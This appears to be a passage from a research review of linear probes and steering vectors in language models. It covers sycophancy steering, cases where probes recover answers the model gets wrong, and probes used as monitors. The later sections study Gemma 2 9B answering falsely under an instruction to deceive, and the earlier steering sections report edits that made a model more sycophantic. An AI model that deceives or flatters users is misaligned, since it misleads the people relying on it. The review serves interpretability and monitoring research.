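| Deception, role-play | 0.13, 0.35 | −0.02, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.21 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.72, 1.34 | 0.12, 0.32 | 0.25, 0.68 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | −0.92, 0.40 | near 0 at both | 0.54, 0.77 |

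The standard strength follows Marks and Tegmark's scaling, which again makes the logistic edits shorter than the mean difference. Bajwa and Poesio nevertheless treat the scaling as making the directions comparable.

The doubled edits give a rough check on whether edit length explains the gap between the two methods. A logistic edit at double strength is longer than the standard mean-difference edit if the angle between the directions is below 60 degrees. For high stakes, the doubled logistic edit scores 0.32, well below the mean difference's 0.72, so length probably isn't the whole explanation. With learned token weights, though, the doubled edit scores 0.68 and nearly closes the gap. On role-play, it scores 0.21, more than the standard mean difference's 0.13.

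For sycophancy, the probe with learned token weights steered the model's judgement best. The ordinary logistic probe had almost no effect on the same data, so the cause is more likely the choice of tokens, as Bajwa and Poesio also suggest, than logistic regression. Sycophantic and honest replies differ mainly in the last word or two ("I think 18 − 12 = 5"), and averaging over the whole reply dilutes that difference. A mean difference fitted to the last token detected sycophancy best, at 0.879, but Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with it.

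The results also depend on which outcome is measured. When the model wrote its own replies and another model graded them, steering had little effect on behaviour in most of the tests on new data. The exception was the mean difference for sycophancy at standard strength, which raised the sycophancy grade from 1.04 to 9.42 out of 10 but made the replies much less coherent. The same edit made the model less likely to judge that a transcript was sycophantic. Bajwa and Poesio chose which layers to steer based on the mean difference's effect, and they acknowledge that this gives the mean difference a small advantage.

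### A theorem about the mean difference

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, offer a theoretical reason to prefer mean differences. They consider pairs of activations, $h_+$ from a text with the desired behaviour and $h_-$ from a matching text without it, and look for the one vector $v$ that brings $h_- + v$ closest to $h_+$ on average. With $\Delta = h_+ - h_-$, the average squared distance splits into two parts:

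$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta - v \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta - \mathbb{E}[\Delta] \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta] - v \rVert^2.$$

Only the second part depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v = \mathbb{E}[\Delta]$, the mean difference.

The theorem needs few assumptions about the data, but it assumes that the best edit is the one closest to the target activation in squared distance. This measure counts every direction equally, including those that later layers ignore. In the first three-coordinate example, where the output is $3h_1$ and $h_2$ is an unused copy, the mean difference is $(2, 2, 0)$. The edit $(2, 0, 0)$ changes the output just as much and leaves $h_2$ alone, but it ranks lower by the theorem's criterion. EleutherAI's worst-case proof is more relevant to steering because it concerns what a later layer might read. Neither proof implies that the mean difference has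 the largest effect in a particular model.

Im and Li also tested the methods on seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth seeking, in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. They measured the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The mean difference scored higher than the classifier direction on all seven, by 6 to 27 percentage points, and averaged 71% compared with 56% for the classifier direction.

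This comparison favours the mean difference, because Im and Li scaled the classifier's vector to the standard deviation of the activations along it. If two equally common classes lie a distance $g$ apart along the direction and vary little within each class, the standard deviation is about $g/2$. The classifier's vector is then half as long as it would be under Marks and Tegmark's scaling, which already shortens it. Im and Li note that it can be much too short. They multiplied each method's vector by a factor of up to 3, chosen on validation data. A classifier edit could therefore still cover the distance between the classes, but mean-difference edits had a much wider range of possible lengths.

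### Logistic directions during training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested the directions of logistic probes in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. From training step 1,000 onward, in four kinds of simple task, a probe ranked examples with the target property above those without it at least 99% of the time on validation data. Xun then scaled the probe's direction to length 1, added it to the activations, and measured the change in the correct answer's lead over the next-best token. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions of the same length.

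The other five combinations are weak evidence, because about two of 48 would fall outside that range by chance. Four of the five effects were negative and occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The one positive effect, in the 12B model at step 8,000, was gone by the next checkpoint.

At most early checkpoints, the models could barely do the tasks. At step 1,000, the 12B model's own scores separated right from wrong answers only 52% of the time, compared with 91% at the end. An edit can reveal little about how a model uses information for a task it can't yet do, so the late checkpoints of the larger models matter most. The effects at those checkpoints were also indistinguishable from random.

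The edits may have been too small to show an effect. A vector of length 1 is short compared with a typical residual-stream activation, and random edits of that length did almost nothing either, typically changing the score by 0.03 in the 12B model and less in the smaller ones. It is therefore hard to tell from this test whether a direction is inert or the edit was too weak. Xun replies that the effect stayed flat at every strength tried, but does not report the strengths. A large enough edit in almost any direction should disrupt the output, so the flat effect suggests that none of the edits was that large.

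But Xun's other measurements partly resolve the objection. At the end of training, the 12B model's activations had a typical component of 2.16 along the probe's direction, so two equally common classes can differ along it by at most twice that, or 4.3. The edit of length 1 changed the answer's lead by about 0.002. If effects grow in proportion to length, an edit spanning the whole distance between the classes would change the lead by only about 0.01. Edits of realistic size along this direction therefore seem to have little effect on the answer.

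The model may still use the property. Xun tried only logistic directions, with no other direction as a positive control to show that this kind of edit could change the answer. Arora and colleagues got large effects from penalized logistic directions in the same family of models, on different tasks. The mean difference from Xun's data might also have steered the models. Xun concludes that information becomes readable in models long before it becomes causal, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that these directions rarely had any effect.

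### Choosing a direction

A mean difference can also have no detectable effect on a model's behavior. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that separates cases where a model abandons a correct answer under pressure from cases where it keeps the answer. Erasing the mean difference between these cases at every layer of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter of the original rate. The same edit had no detectable effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

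The Qwen direction was the better classifier (0.778 compared with 0.710), and Aamir and Bin Adil argue that probe quality predicts causal relevance. They tested erasure in only three models, too few to establish this. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives broader support across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering with the mean difference was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along it. Accuracy may therefore help predict which concepts a mean difference can steer, even though it poorly predicts which of two directions for the same concept will steer better.

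The fairest tests of an ordinary probe are AxBench, which tuned the strength for each method, and Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truth, which matched the edits by their side effects. The mean difference did better than the probe in both, except in one of the settings for Gemma. CausalGym is the fairest test of a logistic direction fitted with the right penalty, and there the probe did better. The results of Im and Li and of Bajwa and Poesio agree with AxBench but are weaker evidence, because their logistic edits were shorter.

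The mean difference is therefore a sensible default when researchers can't measure the effect of an edit, since it needs no tuning and avoids the worst failures of unregularized probes. When they can measure the effect, they should also try penalized probes and choose the penalty whose edits work best on held-out examples. Probes tuned this way have not yet been tested on a benchmark like AxBench, so it is unclear whether their advantage on grammar extends to open-ended text.

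## Models that answer wrongly while the right answer is decodable

A probe sometimes recovers the right answer on inputs where the model gives a wrong one. Researchers often take this as a sign that the model knows the answer but fails to express it. Three studies from 2026 report large gaps between what a probe recovers and what the model answers, but each leaves other explanations open.

### A value among decoys

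In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign a word to a key, such as "KEY1 = [apple]". Filler text follows, then a second assignment such as "KEY2 = [banana]", more filler, and a request for the value of KEY1. The filler repeats the competing word 12 times. With about 50 possible answers, guessing would be right 2% of the time.

With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5 3B answered 20% of 800 prompts correctly. In 64% of its errors, it gave one of the other possible answers. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer's activation at the last token, using half of the prompts, and tested it on such errors in the other half. The probe recovered the correct word 73.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a probe on the middle layer.

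This was the best of four results. With twice as much filler, the model got every prompt wrong, and the probe was 39.0% accurate on those errors. In a second task, which gives one key several values in turn and asks for the first, the probe scored 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer.

Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the model's accuracy on the first task from 20.3% to 97.3%. This shows that the model can copy a value from nearby text, but it doesn't test whether the model can use the information the probe found, because the added text supplies the answer again. Karim and colleagues also designed controls that insert an irrelevant statement or the wrong value, but they report results only for repeating the correct assignment.

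Karim and colleagues also patched activations from runs with random filler into runs with decoys, using the instruction-tuned version of the model. They measured the correct answer's lead over the decoy in each run. Replacing the output of one late attention layer closed 18% of the gap between the two runs, while replacing the last MLP's output widened it by 20%. They conclude that late MLPs corrupt the answer. But the wider gap means that the decoy run's own MLP output favoured the correct answer more than its replacement did, so this result is poor evidence that the MLP caused the failure.

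### Causal questions that contradict common sense

Ding and Zhang (2026) tested nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, using 80 prompts from CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning. Each prompt contains a short story that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and a yes-or-no question about it. The models answered between 35% and 52.5% of the questions correctly. A logistic probe on the last token's activation, trained on stories that agree with common sense, scored at least 96.9% in every model.

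The probe may have learned something much simpler than causal reasoning. Its training questions came in pairs that ask whether A causes B and whether B causes A, so word order alone can tell them apart. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the question's format. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe already scored 98.8% on held-out commonsense questions after 4 of the 28 layers, which seems early for the model to have reached a conclusion about a causal story. Probes trained on one wording averaged only 67.2% on other wordings, and some did no better than chance.

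Ding and Zhang tried three interventions on layer 27 of this model. Removing the direction along which paired questions differed most eliminated 96.3% of the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions in a pair. Removing a random direction had no clear effect. However, making two activations more alike tends to make the outputs more alike, whatever the removed direction encodes. LEACE, which removes all linear information about the label, reduced the output difference by only 21.6%.

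Setting the activation's component along the same direction to values typical of commonsense questions, or beyond, changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

Finally, they took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the last token's whole activation at layer 27 with one from a commonsense question that it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 when the replacement came from a random question. But layer 27 is the model's last layer, so the replacement overwrites everything the output matrix receives, and the model gives the other question's answer. The 24 corrections are therefore cases where that answer happened to fit the original question, and they provide no evidence about what the model had encoded for that question.

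The best evidence that the model can work out the answer is behavioural. Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5 7B to choose between two arrows labelled A and B, and it was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 26.3% for a plain yes-or-no question. The correct arrow was always option A, so the test needs repeating with the options reversed. But the model doesn't prefer A in general, since it chose A only 37.5% of the time when the options were "yes" and "no" statements.

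### Relations in design sketches

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) uses engineering sketches written as text, with numerical parameters for each line, circle or other shape. The task is to name the relation between two shapes, which is either one of seven, such as "parallel" or "tangent", or "no constraint". The probe reads the average activation over each shape's tokens.

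Across eight models, the probes had macro-F1 scores between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each label equal weight. Chance is 0.125. Mistral 7B scored lowest because it answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Liang and colleagues used prompts without any geometry to estimate each model's preference for particular labels, but after they corrected for this preference, the models still scored only 0.142 to 0.380.

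The patching experiment added noise to one shape's input and then restored the clean activation at a later point. Restoring it at layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of the cases where the noise had changed it. The experiment measured only the probe's prediction, so it doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on the same information.

Steering with the mean difference between "no constraint" and "parallel" produced the answer "parallel" at most 7.0% of the time, compared with up to 8.2% for random directions. Some edits were strong enough to change the model's answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest edit at layer 4 changed 87.5% of the answers, mostly to labels other than the intended one.

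Fine-tuning on 400 examples raised three models' scores from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699, slightly above probes trained on the same examples. Decision trees given only the sketches' numbers reached at most 0.484 with this much data, so the pretrained activations contain features that make the relations easier to learn. But fine-tuning can also teach a model to compute the relation, so its success doesn't show that the original model already computed it.

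### Why a probe can be right when the model is wrong

A probe learns from labelled examples and may do part of the task itself. Suppose an activation stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as separate coordinates, and the question is which is larger. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ computes $a - b$, whose sign always gives the right answer, even if the model never compares the numbers. Probes could do something similar with the sketches. With the full training data, decision trees scored 0.697 at recovering the relations from the raw numbers, almost as well as the probes did from activations. Probes on models with random weights, which had learned nothing about geometry, scored between 0.475 and 0.546.

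Labels can also correlate with patterns that have little to do with the question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions contained an error. In the 0.6B model, a probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96.2% of the time. It still did so 81.7% of the time when they removed the premises, although validity depends on them. But part of the signal was genuine. For errors that only swapped the roles of words in the sentence, removing the premises lowered the probe's score from 91.5% to 59.2%.

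Testing a probe only on the model's errors gives it another advantage, because the model's accuracy on them is zero by definition. The 4B model misjudged 82 of 1,200 conclusions, and a probe judged 52 of these correctly. But the probe's accuracy on all 1,200 was 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%. The probe therefore made about 60 errors, and about 30 of them must have been on conclusions that the model got right. This selection matters less for Karim and colleagues' result, because their model failed on most prompts.

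The three main studies differ in how well they test these explanations:

| Control | Karim and colleagues | Ding and Zhang | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled labels | None reported | 64% to 69% accuracy | Close to chance |
| Model with random weights | None reported | None reported | 0.475 to 0.546 |
| Classifier on the input alone | None reported | None reported | Up to 0.697 |
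| Other wordings or data | None reported | 67.2% on average | 0.640 to 0.655, with new probes |
| Correction for answer bias | None reported | Tried for one wording | Gap narrowed but remained |

Ding and Zhang's control, a version of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, gives both questions in a pair the same random label. It therefore tests only whether the probe memorises which causes and effects appear together, and doesn't address word order.

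### Answers already present in the output scores

When a probe reads an answer that the model has computed but not given, the same information may be visible in the model's output scores, because the model's answer shows only which option scored highest. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a simple example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Let the correct answer $z$ be 0 or 1, and suppose the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $z - 2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe for $z$ can be right on every error, but $z$ can also be read from the second score, which is $-2$ when $z = 0$ and $-1$ when $z = 1$.

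Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, even though a probe of its activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96.4% of the time. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" ranked them correctly 88.7% of the time. Shifting the threshold between the two answers by a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on kinds of argument not used for the fit. In the 8B model, the probe's advantage over the score difference was less than 1 percentage point.

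*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on medical cases written by doctors. A probe ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones 98.2% of the time, while the model's answers detected 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the probe's score measures ranking while the model's detection rate also depends on the threshold for calling a case hazardous. A model with perfect ranking could still detect only 45% of hazards if its threshold were too strict.

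Ravulapalli and Chadha made a fairer comparison on a task much like Karim and colleagues'. They trained one decoder on the final activation of Pythia 1.4B and another on the model's scores for the 25 possible answers. On 193 prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%. The activation decoder therefore showed no advantage, though with only 20 training examples per answer, the test could have missed a modest one.

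Karim and colleagues compared their probe only with the model's chosen answer, so their result doesn't show that the model's output scores lacked information about the correct word. Their probe read the final layer, after which the model applies only the output matrix. The scores normally preserve nearly everything in that layer's activation, because the vocabulary has far more words than the activation has dimensions.

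Correcting for label preferences left most of the gap in the sketches, so a badly placed threshold does not explain every gap. Ding and Zhang fitted a correction for one wording of their question, then dismissed the correction as an artefact because one threshold separated their calibration examples perfectly. But perfect separation means the model's scores already distinguished those examples.

### Truth features in a model told to answer falsely

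A model may also answer wrongly because it is prompted to. Tiwari and colleagues studied this in Gemma 2 9B, using true and false statements like those in the Llama 2 experiments. When instructed to deceive, the model answered "True" or "False" correctly only 40% of the time, while a truth probe on its activations under the same instruction ranked true statements above false ones 98% of the time.

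Few of the sparse autoencoder features most aligned with this probe are among those that most affect the model's answer. Tiwari and colleagues found an overlap of about 12% both for the top 16 features and for the top 200. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, still far more than the roughly 2 expected by chance.

Removing the shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference, because the 16 features best aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the 16 shared features, yet removing them flipped fewer answers. Removing the 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive flipped only 5.4%; a feature can have a strong effect per unit of activity but rarely be active.

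The low overlap means that a feature's alignment with the probe's direction is a poor guide to the feature's effect. The direction as a whole still affects the answers, since removing it flipped 18.1% of them.

None of this made the model honest. In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features carry evidence for "True", so removing them pushes answers towards "False". The imbalance supports this less than it seems to, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements. If every answer had been equally likely to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would still have been from "True" to "False". The fall in accuracy implies that roughly 74 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so the edit made the model follow the instruction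 to deceive more often.

The main results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. The method also depends on the autoencoder preserving the probe's signal. For a probe that detects cheating on programming tests in Qwen3 8B, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of that signal, and removing 50 selected features changed 2.1% of the probe's predictions on the original activations.

Tiwari and colleagues left logistic regression out of the main experiment because the features it weighted most heavily depended on the regularization penalty. Of all the features that ranked in the top 30 with either no penalty or the strongest penalty, only 7% did so with both, although training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher.

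### Monitoring a model and changing it

A probe can be a useful monitor even if the model doesn't use the information the probe decodes. The medical probe could flag a hazard that the model's answer misses, and it wouldn't matter whether the probe or the model computed that the case was hazardous. But the probe should do better than simpler monitors. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out their conclusions, a classifier that used only 10 surface features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

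The truth probe on Gemma's activations distinguishes true statements from false ones even when the model is following an instruction to deceive. The probe can't detect a lie by itself, so a monitor would have to compare its output with the model's answer. Using a probe to predict what the model will do is risky if the probe decodes information the model doesn't use, because the model's behaviour can change while the probe's output stays the same.

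Further training can make a probe out of date. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo 3 7B through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of probes refitted at each stage fell only to 79.2%. A probe's failure to find an answer also doesn't prove that the answer is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf in which edits steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model even though three kinds of decoder had failed to find the answer.

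A probe can sometimes supply a direction that changes a model's answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed activations in Pythia 1.4B away from the model's answer and towards the probe's whenever the two differed. At the end of training, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while random edits of the same size corrected 21. The probe-guided edits raised accuracy on all prompts from 32.3% to 75.3%.

These edits were half as long as the activation, and their success doesn't show that the model had the right answer and failed to use it. At an earlier stage of training, pushing towards the true answer corrected 239 of 298 errors, but pushing towards the probe's answer corrected only 56 and slightly lowered overall accuracy. The edit can make the model give almost any answer the researchers choose, so the benefit depends on how often the probe is right.
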